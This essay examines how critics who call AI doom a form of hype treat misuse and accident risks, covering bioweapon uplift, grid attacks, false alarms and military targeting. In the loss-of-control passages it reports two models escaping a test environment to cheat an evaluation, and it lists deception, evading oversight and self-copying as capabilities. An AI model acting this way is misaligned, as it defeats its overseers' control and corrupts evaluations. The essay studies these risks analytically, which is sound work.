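# How critics who equate AI doom with AI hype treat accident and misuse risk

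## What the critics claim, and which risks need no superintelligence

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) often runs between people who warn that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity and people who promise that it will soon bring vast benefits. Critics of both camps call the first group doomers and the second boosters. Since about 2021, a loose group of linguists, sociologists, computer scientists and journalists has made the one-myth claim, which is that doomers and boosters share one mistaken belief about how powerful or mind-like AI is or will soon be.

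Much of the dispute is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. But people also worry about AI that helps someone make a weapon or black out a city, or that misreads a radar signal, and an AI could do any of these without being smarter than the people around it. Whether the claim that doom and hype are one myth applies to these risks depends on what doomers and boosters have in common, and the critics do not all agree on that.

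### What doomers and boosters have in common

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, are the bluntest of the critics who equate AI doom with AI hype. In an interview for the KQED podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender paraphrased the doomers as saying that AI is a thing, is imminent, is inevitable, and will kill us all. She called this and the boosters' view "the same position with just a different twist at the end", since boosters expect AI to solve all our problems instead.

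This is a claim about a shared factual belief, so evidence about what the machines can do counts for or against it. But the critics disagree on what the belief is. Bender rejects the term "artificial intelligence" itself, because in her view it names no coherent set of technologies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, accept the term. In a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes, they fault both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as "akin to a separate species", and they add that calling AI normal does not understate its impact. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), a news column, said that doomers and "accelerationists" such as the investor Marc Andreessen share one view of AI's power. Metaviews' *262* (2026), a newsletter, describes a shared moral premise instead, that minds rank by intelligence and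 that intelligence is destiny. Because this premise is moral, no test of a chatbot could refute it.

Another charge is that talk of doom leaves people too distracted to notice AI's daily harms. Bender and Hanna open *The AI Con* (2025) with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI ending in disaster. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse". Their examples of the harms it obscures include the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 after face-recognition software wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to footage of a theft. Bender counts doom talk as a kind of hype, so the charge applies to boosters as well. The arrest proves that the harm is real, but proving that talk of extinction drew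 attention away from it would take evidence about what senators and newspapers would otherwise have discussed.

Other critics trace AI doom and AI hype to the same people, money and ideology. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, a 2023 essay in New Lines Magazine, points out that Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, both practised at making big promises about technology, were also among the loudest voices on an AI apocalypse. Both men had links to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to do the most good with the resources they have, and the essay traces their ideas about AI to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Hanna told KQED that doomers and boosters are often the same people or move in the same circles. In a passage from their book quoted by Religion News Service, she and Bender write that nearly all doomers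 consider AI development a net good and that many built careers on it.

A shared origin is a reason for suspicion but little more. The New Lines essayist concedes that Musk and Bankman-Fried might believe what they say, and that members of an online community aren't wrong just because they have been obsessed for years.

The critics' claim can be wrong on one of these readings and right on another. Suppose an AI company warns that its chatbot might help a terrorist grow a virus. The company need not think the chatbot is superhuman, so the charge of a false shared belief doesn't apply. The charge of self-interest may still apply, because the warning also advertises the product. The charge of distraction may apply too, if officials who would have looked into wrongful arrests now spend their time on viruses. A critic who switches between these readings without saying so can seem to have answered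 the warning about the virus after answering only the one about superintelligence.

### Sorting the risks

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. An accident is unintended harm that happens because an AI system fails or because people designed, connected or supervised it badly. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

Accident and misalignment overlap. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a mistake at OpenAI, where researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting replies by giving it a numerical reward for good ones. While tidying the code, somebody flipped the sign of the reward, and overnight the training pushed the model towards hateful and sexually explicit text. An ordinary human error had produced a system that was optimised for the reverse of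 what its makers wanted but was in no way superhuman.

A risk's size is separate from its cause. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass death or the collapse of vital services, that need not threaten humanity's survival. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Hendrycks and his co-authors give the example of an unending dystopia for that kind of loss. The Black Death, which by their figure killed 200 million people, was catastrophic but not existential, because humanity recovered. Showing that AI will not end the human race therefore does not rule out a disaster on the scale of a plague.

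Hendrycks and his co-authors divided catastrophic AI risks into four categories by source. Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm. An AI race is competition that pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand over decisions to them. Organisational risks are accidents like the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, which grow out of complicated technology and weak safety habits. Rogue AIs covers the problem of controlling a technology more intelligent than its makers. All three men worked at the Center for AI Safety and took extinction seriously, but only the last category is defined by superior machine intelligence. Anyone who treats doom literature as being about superintelligence alone overlooks the other three.

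A newer scheme is now the common reference. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include reliability failures, where a system does not work as its developer or user intended, and loss of control. Systemic risks are the effects of wide adoption on jobs and on people's capacity to decide for themselves. This scheme drops the arms race as a separate category and has no heading for military AI, so a faulty weapons system fits best under reliability failures.

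More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Kapoor was in the writing group and Narayanan was a senior adviser. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent any one contributor's views, but two of the best-known critics who equate AI doom with AI hype did help with a document that has one section on cyberattacks and another on biological and chemical weapons.

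### Four cases

A novice who wants to make a pathogen has the intent and can do the physical work, but an AI system would have to supply the knowledge the novice lacks and explain, as often as needed, why the last step failed. This help is measured as uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools that person already had.

Hendrycks and his co-authors cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they reason that the danger grows in proportion to that number. By that reasoning, an AI assistant that gave more people this ability would increase the danger even if it provided no knowledge beyond what those 30,000 already have. By late 2025, AI models could supply much of that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of domain experts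 at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They are much less sure how much this helps in practice. One study found that AI helped people substantially on harmless stand-in tasks, compared with a group that had only the internet. Earlier studies, with small samples and weaker models, had found little or no benefit. Some experts think the need for equipment, controlled materials and difficult procedures still stops most novices. Several developers nonetheless added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out the danger.

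The dispute is therefore over the size of the uplift and the strength of the remaining barriers, and neither side needs a view on superintelligence. AI can add to chemical weapons risk without superintelligence too. In 2022 researchers took a drug-design system, which was far narrower than a chatbot and could only propose molecules, and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, although these were designs on a computer and somebody would still have had to make them.

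An attack on a power grid is even easier to imagine, because it has happened without AI. In 2015 a cyberwarfare unit of the Russian military broke into Ukraine's grid and cut off power to more than 200,000 people for several hours. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that physically damaging infrastructure takes skill that perhaps only states have. AI might change how many groups can attempt such attacks, and how often. To carry one out, an AI must find flaws in software, write code to exploit them and keep track of its progress through a long series of steps.

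By the end of 2025 AI systems could do the first two well and the last one badly. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion and stepped in only at critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, and noted that the systems lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, so the net effect is uncertain. To be catastrophic, a blackout would also have to be far wider or longer than one of several hours, which would take more attackers or more persistent ones, but not a superintelligence. By late 2026 the worry was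 standard. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the abuse of AI in cybersecurity as a major area of risk among the findings of an expert panel convened by Stanford.

A weapons system can create danger simply by raising a false alarm. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the early-warning system showed several American missiles approaching. Protocol required him to treat the signal as a real attack, but he correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. The cause was a rare technical malfunction. Hendrycks and his co-authors observe that with an AI in control, the same error could have started a nuclear war.

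They argue that the danger lies in the authority a program is given, so a crude program wired to a launch system is as dangerous as a brilliant one, and possibly more so. They compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. Markets recovered quickly, but cities hit by a nuclear strike would not. Capability still matters indirectly, because the faster and better AI gets at digesting information, the more tempting it becomes to let it decide. A reputation for capability can have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues describe "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, and an officer who had heard for years that the computer was smarter than he was might have made a different call from Petrov's. Critics of hype can add to the warning here, since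 overrating the machine is part of what makes it dangerous.

Unlike the other risks, a superintelligence escaping control requires the machine itself to outmanoeuvre everyone who tries to stop it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for severe loss of control: an AI system has the capabilities to undermine human control, it tends to use them that way, and people deploy it where it gets the chance. The capabilities include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, evading oversight, recognising when it is being tested and copying itself to new hardware. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of some of these capabilities, but at levels too low for severe loss of control. Experts disagree over whether AI will ever develop the rest.

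They also disagree over how much capability would be enough, so "loss of control" covers more than this last case. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left the isolated environment where the company was testing them and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for publishing AI models. Nobody had ordered them to do this; they were trying to cheat on an evaluation. The models were not superintelligent, and the incident falls far short of humanity permanently losing control of a machine. But it does mean that arguing against superintelligence doesn't rule out every uncontrolled AI. Only the scenario in which a machine permanently outwits its makers, because it far exceeds them, depends on superintelligence.

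The dangers of the novice, the grid and the false alarm do not depend on superintelligence. A critic may write about them at length without applying the one-myth argument to them, or may not mention them even though the argument, read as a charge of self-interest or distraction, still applies. So for each critic, whether they discuss these three dangers is a separate question from whether their argument about doomers and boosters gives any reason to discount them.

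## 2021 to 2024: the critics answer the warnings of extinction

### Criti-hype

The suspicion that a warning about technology can double as an advertisement is older than ChatGPT. In February 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, posted *You're Doing It Wrong*, an essay about his fellow critics' mistakes. Vinsel (2021) thought it mostly good that more people than ever might be writing about technology's problems, but he objected to what he named "criti-hype", criticism that takes a vendor's astonishing claims about its product and, without checking them, turns them into fears.

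In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw describes coming across the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps pitching to investors. The "ray" is Doctorow's name for the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds reinforces that claim.

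Vinsel wrote nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, but his idea was easy to apply to AI. A podcast episode about his essay, Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, introduced criti-hype as a kind of "techno doomerism". The host joked about an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "fires all the nukes or turns us all into paperclips". An AGI is a hypothetical system that could do most of the mental work people do. The host said people tell you such things when they're selling something. Many later critics also interpreted AI warnings by asking what the person giving the warning had to sell.

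Vinsel's idea works well against some warnings and badly against others. People who fear that AI will outwit humanity assume that the product is, or soon will be, as powerful as the vendor hopes, so it makes sense to check the vendor's claim first. People who fear that the product will fail in a hospital or a missile battery already doubt the vendor's claim that it works, so nobody can dismiss their fear as criti-hype. Misuse falls between the two, because a chatbot has to be good at something before it can help a poisoner, but it needn't be as good as the advertisements claim.

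Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports his complaint that scholars who publicly deplore the harms of technology spend their research time on hyped inventions that few people use and that have not yet hurt anyone. Starting with present harms is sensible advice for a scholar choosing a topic, but it would be a less reliable way to rank dangers, because some dangers, such as a reactor meltdown, hurt no one until they happen.

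### The letters of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. The letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked them to use the time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

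The letter's best-known questions were whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace them, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. These are fears about misalignment in very capable machines. But as New Lines Magazine acknowledged, the signatories also raised concerns about disinformation, which is a kind of misuse, and the loss of jobs to automation.

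A second text followed on 30 May. In its single sentence, reported by Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the signatories asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed it with more than 350 others. The sentence doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so people who feared a superintelligence, an engineered virus or a false alarm in a missile bunker could all agree to it. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war only as comparisons, so readers cannot tell from it whether the signatories thought AI might bring about either one.

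Some warnings of extinction did not depend on superintelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, had already argued that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent, or even as capable as a person. But this was a minority approach. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposed ways existing systems could worsen other existential risks, and complained that the field rarely if ever discussed them, because many of its scenarios relied on AI at least as capable as a human. Critics in 2023 who took extinction warnings to be about superhuman machines were therefore right about much of the literature, but not all of it.

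The best-known reply to the pause letter came on 31 March from researchers whose own work the letter had cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known informally as "Stochastic Parrots". Their statement, published by DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, accused the letter of ignoring the harms that AI was already doing. They listed three of them:

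- companies exploit workers and take data without permission to build products that enrich a few firms;
- synthetic text and images flood the world, reproducing prejudice and making it harder to find out what is true;
- power gathers in a few hands and deepens inequality.

They also wanted the people affected by AI to have a say, including immigrants who face automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering the models' output.

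The four did address misuse in their reply, but by governments and companies rather than terrorists, and they did not mention weapons or attacks on infrastructure. They came closer to discussing accidents. They wrote that language inflating what these systems can do lures people into "uncritically trusting the outputs". That kind of trust is how an officer comes to act on a false alarm. The four said the companies that build and deploy these tools should be responsible for making them safe, and that builders should be accountable for whatever their products produce. They seem to have had more immediate harms in mind, but that rule would also cover a chatbot that told a plant operator to open the wrong valve.

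They also made the one-myth claim, writing that the public should not let a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" distract it. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. Elon Musk signed the letter, and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving it about €3.5 million.

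The New Lines essay on hype and panic also appeared that spring. Its example of what really goes wrong with chatbots is Tay, a Microsoft bot that went online in 2016 and began posting racist abuse. Tay was an accident in the sense used here, since Microsoft neither wanted nor foresaw the abuse. The essayist used the case to show that a system can do harm without a mind, but did not consider weapons or the failure of critical machinery, where the same lesson would have applied with more at stake.

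Later in the year, *AI Risks*, an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, did include weapons in its survey of the debate. The essay, which first ran in the New York Times and also appeared on Schneier on Security, sorts the people who warn about AI into three factions. Doomsayers fear a godlike machine that kills or enslaves everyone. Reformers, with whom Schneier and Sanders side, are concerned with racist policing, sexist hiring software and underpaid workers. Warriors talk about national security and imagine terrorists and criminals with "unfettered access to technologies of mass destruction".

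Schneier and Sanders assigned terrorist misuse to the warriors, not the doomsayers. They put "killer robots" on the reformers' list, as something that military automation may one day produce. Unlike many writers that year, they saw that one can fear an AI-assisted weapon without believing in superintelligence, but they mostly discussed who benefits from that fear. They granted that some warriors act on genuine security concerns and said that others want money. They wrote that Altman and Zuckerberg were pushing for rules against criminals and terrorists that would be expensive to follow, and so would protect large companies from small ones. That may well be true, but a legislator can't learn from it whether a chatbot could give a terrorist useful help, which Schneier and Sanders did not try to estimate.

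They were less worried than DAIR about dividing attention. They warned against letting apocalyptic predictions "strategically distract" from immediate concerns, but also wrote that a civilisation ought to be able to tackle more than one problem at a time.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

DAIR's charge of distraction is a claim about cause and effect, so it is testable. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) separates two models of how the distraction might work. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, admits that his own sympathies are with AI safety, the field concerned with machines escaping human control. He defines AI ethics as the field that deals with present-day problems such as bias, privacy and deepfakes.

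If the total attention that safety and ethics get is fixed, any attention that safety gains comes from ethics. This is what people mean when they say that doom "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". But alarm about extinction might also make people take AI's effects more seriously in general, which would increase the total. Ethics would then lose attention only if the total grew by less than the attention to safety did.

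Häggström found two early studies of whether concern about AI safety draws attention away from AI ethics. In 2023 Grunewald found that several measures of the attention and resources going to AI ethics had risen substantially between the spring's open letters and the end of the year. The letters may not have caused the rise, since ChatGPT was new, GPT-4 had just come out, and interest in AI was growing generally. An experiment by Friedrich, also in 2023, deals better with that problem. It found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing ethics problems. Häggström called neither study conclusive, and claimed only that it was too early for critics to be so sure of the damage.

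Later survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, published in the journal PNAS in 2025, support the same conclusion. According to a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry.

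The survey of the public is much weaker evidence about institutions. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings in a year, and a foundation that funds one laboratory can't spend the same money on another. The review leaves open how doom talk affects official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites an opposing argument from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who hold that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms. They might point to Schumer's Senate forum as an example, but no survey of the public can settle whether the forum displaced other issues.

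*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, addresses a common version of the charge, that talk of doom fuels hype and investment. Critics who say this must show both that such talk has this effect and that the extra investment draws effort away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation of the timing, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. It concedes that distraction could happen where speakers keep to abstract talk of future systems and explicitly play down the harms of present ones.

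Gebru thinks she has experienced exactly this. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation, she recalled that when a CNN interviewer asked Hinton about her concerns over language models, he called her concerns minuscule compared with his. Häggström says such remarks are rare and the requests to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Both can be right, since a few dismissive words from someone as famous as Hinton may reach more people than many complaints about him.

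All of this evidence has two limits. First, the studies compare extinction with present-day harms, and a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't clearly fit either group. It needs no superintelligence, but it is also not among the documented daily harms that DAIR listed. The studies therefore don't show whether a hearing on biological weapons takes time away from wrongful arrests. Second, even if someone proved that distraction occurs, that would have no bearing on how large a risk is. Häggström makes this point about extinction. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called that risk a "ghost story", and if she is right, the money should go elsewhere, but she would have to show that the risk isn't real.

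### The TESCREAL paper and systems without a purpose

Gebru went on to write a longer attack on AGI with the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who had spent years in the movement they were criticising. Gebru and Torres published their paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" in the journal First Monday in 2024. The acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies:

- transhumanism, the hope of using technology to transcend the human body;
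- extropianism, its first organised form;
- singularitarianism, which expects machine intelligence to take off explosively;
- cosmism, which looks forward to remaking the universe;
- rationalism, the effort to perfect one's reasoning;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which judges actions mainly by their effects on the far future.

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the pursuit of AGI. Their claim that doom and hype are one myth is about ideology. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres said that doomers and accelerationists, who want to build AI faster, share a vision of digital immortality and space colonies. The two groups differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, does not object to worrying about catastrophe as such. Torres told the audience that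 one can reject longtermism and still care about climate change and how nuclear waste is stored.

The paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers normally begin with a purpose, such as finding tumours in mammograms. That purpose determines the software's inputs, which are X-ray images from certain machines, and its intended outputs. These in turn determine the conditions in which the software has to work, such as the ages of the patients and the quality of the scans. Once engineers know the conditions, they can write the tests and decide beforehand how many missed tumours would count as failure.

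OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This purpose is so broad that nobody can list the conditions in which such a system will operate. Without that list, nobody can say which tests are right, how many are enough, or what would count as failing. Gebru and Torres conclude in their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that such undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Instead, they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.

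Gebru and Torres make an argument about accidents that doesn't depend on superintelligence and applies to products already on sale. They write that the quest for AGI has produced "current (real, non-AGI) systems that are unscoped and thus unsafe", a passage Jaiswal (2025) quotes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A chatbot sold as suitable for anything has this problem however capable it is. Gebru and Torres think the size of the training data makes the problem worse, because developers are less likely to document or understand what went into the model.

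The step from "unscoped" to "unsafe" needs more support, because a system that nobody can show to be safe is not necessarily dangerous. The difference hardly matters for a program that suggests birthday messages, which most people would use anyway, but it matters a great deal for a reactor control, where the usual rule is to keep out any part that nobody has shown to be safe. The argument is therefore strongest for safety-critical systems, which Gebru and Torres say less about than bias and exploited labour. Safety engineers made that case for weapons and nuclear plants from 2024 onwards.

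A defender of general-purpose AI can answer that the buyer supplies the missing purpose. A hospital that wants a chatbot to summarise patients' notes can define the task, set the conditions and test for them. This is a fair reply, but a defender who makes it concedes that the company selling the chatbot for every use has not shown it safe for any particular one, and that the hospital must now take on that expensive duty. The defender also assumes that staff will keep to the tested use, when a nurse with a general chatbot open may well ask it about a dose.

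Misuse is even harder to fit into such a scheme, because the attacker chooses the purpose. But an evaluator can test for a single danger without listing every other use, for example by asking a model how to make a nerve agent. If the model explains how, it has clearly failed. A refusal is weaker evidence, because someone else may find a wording that works. Gebru and Torres are right that no set of such tests can certify that a model is safe, but the tests are still worth running.

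In the paper, Gebru and Torres also accuse companies of "co-opting" safety. They argue that by presenting the building of AGI as a safety project, a company can call itself the guardian of humanity's future while it sells unsafe products and avoids blame for the harm they do. They object that "safety" has come to mean how a future machine will behave, when it should mean how the company's product behaves.

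### The podcast on dangerous capabilities

Researchers at Google DeepMind had meanwhile tried out a set of evaluations, each looking for one danger, on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. They described the work in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Bender and Hanna's podcast criticized the paper in detail that June in the episode *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024). Hanna was away, so Bender was joined by Ali Alkhatib, a computer scientist and former director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco.

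The abstract, which Alkhatib read aloud, names four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model's capacity to set itself up and spread) and self-reasoning (its capacity to reason about itself). An appendix gives a preliminary framework for a fifth, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The researchers reported no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged "early warning signs". None of the five areas requires a superhuman machine, and two of them, cybersecurity and the dangers in the appendix, are plain cases of misuse. Persuasion can also be misuse.

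Bender and Alkhatib mostly criticized the framing. They objected that the researchers had put the paper on a preprint server without peer review, where its resemblance to published research gave it unearned prestige. They also objected to words such as "deception" and "honest agent", because a language model only continues text and has no intentions, honest or dishonest. Alkhatib compared the exercise to asking a friend whether her chair had woken up and started eating her, and then taking credit for keeping her safe.

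The objection about intentions has some force for deception, where DeepMind's wording suggests that the system has a mind, but very little for hacking. A program can find a vulnerability in a bank's software without intending to, and the thief who runs it already intends to do harm.

The critics did examine some evidence. In one persuasion test, participants talked to a chatbot and could then give some or all of a £20 bonus to charity. The largest average donation, about £4, came from those who talked to the mid-sized Gemini model. The researchers reported a small positive effect. Alkhatib replied that the 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped, so nobody could claim any effect with statistical confidence, and he called reporting one a first-year mistake.

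Alkhatib's rule is also a common mistake. If two independent averages each have a standard error of s, their 95% intervals each reach 1.96s to either side and overlap until the averages are 3.92s apart. But the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1.41s, so it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level once it exceeds 2.77s. When the averages are between 2.77s and 3.92s apart, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant. Alkhatib may have been right to doubt DeepMind's claim, since heavy overlap would leave it weak, but overlap alone does not refute it.

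Other criticisms were sounder. Bender noted that outsiders could not reproduce the results with Google's public products, because DeepMind had tested versions without the usual safety training. She also thought DeepMind had misused a source, citing a 2020 paper by McGuffie and Newhouse as if it were about an AI that recruits extremists by persuading them itself. Bender, who knew the paper, said the risk it described was that people could use a language model to fill message boards with posts so that a would-be recruit felt less alone. She evidently takes this misuse risk seriously.

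DeepMind's researchers had written that they did not target "highly contextualized misuse scenarios", such as particular groups spreading disinformation on social media. Bender took this as an admission that they were avoiding real harms. Alkhatib said it was like wanting to be a surgeon while disliking bodily fluids. On this point, both critics were asking for more work on misuse.

They said much less about weapons. Alkhatib suspected that the fifth category was included to attract money from the US Department of Defense. He doubted that a language model would help anyone build a nuclear bomb more than "literally any book" on the subject, and Bender added that any effective way of looking up information would help as much. Comparing a model with other sources is the right way to judge uplift, but neither of them offered any measurement, and a book cannot examine a failed experiment and suggest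 what to change. This may not matter for a nuclear weapon, because uranium is harder to get than advice. Their argument is weaker for a virus, because the ability to troubleshoot is one of the things a novice lacks.

The discussion gave listeners good reasons to distrust the persuasion tests, but it did not address the cybersecurity results or whether Gemini could break into a computer. With ten minutes left for the paper, Bender said that they had "skipped over all of the other equally baseless evaluations" and moved on to a section she found hilarious, in which professional forecasters predicted future results.

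In the last part of the episode, Bender and Alkhatib turned to news items, and computer security came up again. A hacker had written a tool that extracted everything recorded by Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a log of what appears on the user's screen. They immediately explained how an abusive partner could use such a log. They then discussed ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. An audit had found that 87 percent of the ShotSpotter alerts New York police had responded to were false alarms. Both speakers readily treated misuse and system failure as serious when the product was already in use.

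## 2024 to 2026: safety engineers on AI in weapons and nuclear plants

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. The producers of *Computer Says Kill*, a podcast series from Computer Says Maybe, describe her as an expert in designing safety-critical systems for energy grids, nuclear plants and weapons. Like Gebru and Torres, she holds that nobody can show a system is safe without first saying what it is for. In papers from October 2024 to November 2025, she and her co-authors applied that rule to armies and nuclear regulators. They take the failure of critical systems more seriously than most other critics of AI hype do.

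### What safety engineers ask for

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain how safety engineers work. For these engineers, safety means keeping a system from endangering its surroundings, even when it does what its makers intended. Once they know how and where the system will be used, they ask what could go wrong and how one fault might lead to another. Someone has to decide how often a failure is tolerable. Finally, the builders write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for one application in one environment. Aviation authorities work this way when they certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

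Khlaaf and Myers West take their account of tolerable failure from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and a democratic public, through its representatives and regulators, should decide how much of it to bear. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both.

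A hypothetical example shows why the tolerable error rate matters. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day about parcels and gets 99 percent of them right. Ten customers a day get a wrong answer, most of them ring back, and the shop may reasonably keep the chatbot.

Suppose an army runs software of the same quality over a district of 100,000 people, 500 of whom are fighters. The software correctly flags 99 percent of the fighters, or 495 people, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the 99,500 civilians, or 995 people. Because civilians far outnumber fighters, they make up two-thirds of the 1,490 people flagged, even though the software classified 99 percent of the district correctly. For civilians to make up only 1 percent of the list, the software could wrongly flag only about 5 of them, so it would have to make that mistake about 200 times less often.

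A reactor's emergency shutdown system is rarely needed, so engineers ask how often it fails when it is. Suppose each of 400 reactors needs it once a year. The first two columns below give the standard grades that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, and the third applies them to this hypothetical fleet.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure when needed | Time between failures across the fleet |
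|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 9 days to 3 months |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 3 months to 2.5 years |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2.5 to 25 years |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 25 to 250 years |

A shutdown system as reliable as the chatbot would be on the border between the two lowest grades, and a shutdown would fail somewhere in the fleet every three months. No regulator would accept such a system, even though a failed shutdown need not mean a meltdown, because plants have other barriers.

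The builders must also prove that the system meets its grade. Engineers who rely on testing alone need about 30,000 consecutive tests without a failure, under conditions like those the system will meet in use, to be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 times. A few hundred exam questions can't provide that evidence. In an interview summarised in the AI Now Institute's *Why human control isn't enough in military AI with Heidy Khlaaf*, Khlaaf distinguishes a model's accuracy, which is a narrow score, from performance in the field, where the data may be out of date and systems may work badly together.

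A defender of the targeting software could reply that human analysts pick the wrong people too. Khlaaf and Myers West refuse to use average human performance as the threshold, because AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. That is a good reason to test the software for its own kinds of failure, but a weaker one for leaving out the comparison with human analysts, since people in the district would want to know which method puts fewer of them on the list.

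### Targeting software and *Mind the Gap*

Khlaaf and Myers West first wrote about military AI with Meredith Whittaker of the messaging company Signal, who called extinction risk a "ghost story". In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers' fixation on "hypothetical" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has hidden how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance.

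Khlaaf and her co-authors draw their main evidence of harm from Gaza, where Israeli forces used AI systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy to help choose targets. They say these systems drew fallible conclusions from personal data and contributed to a large civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind ChatGPT, and present the systems as a precedent.

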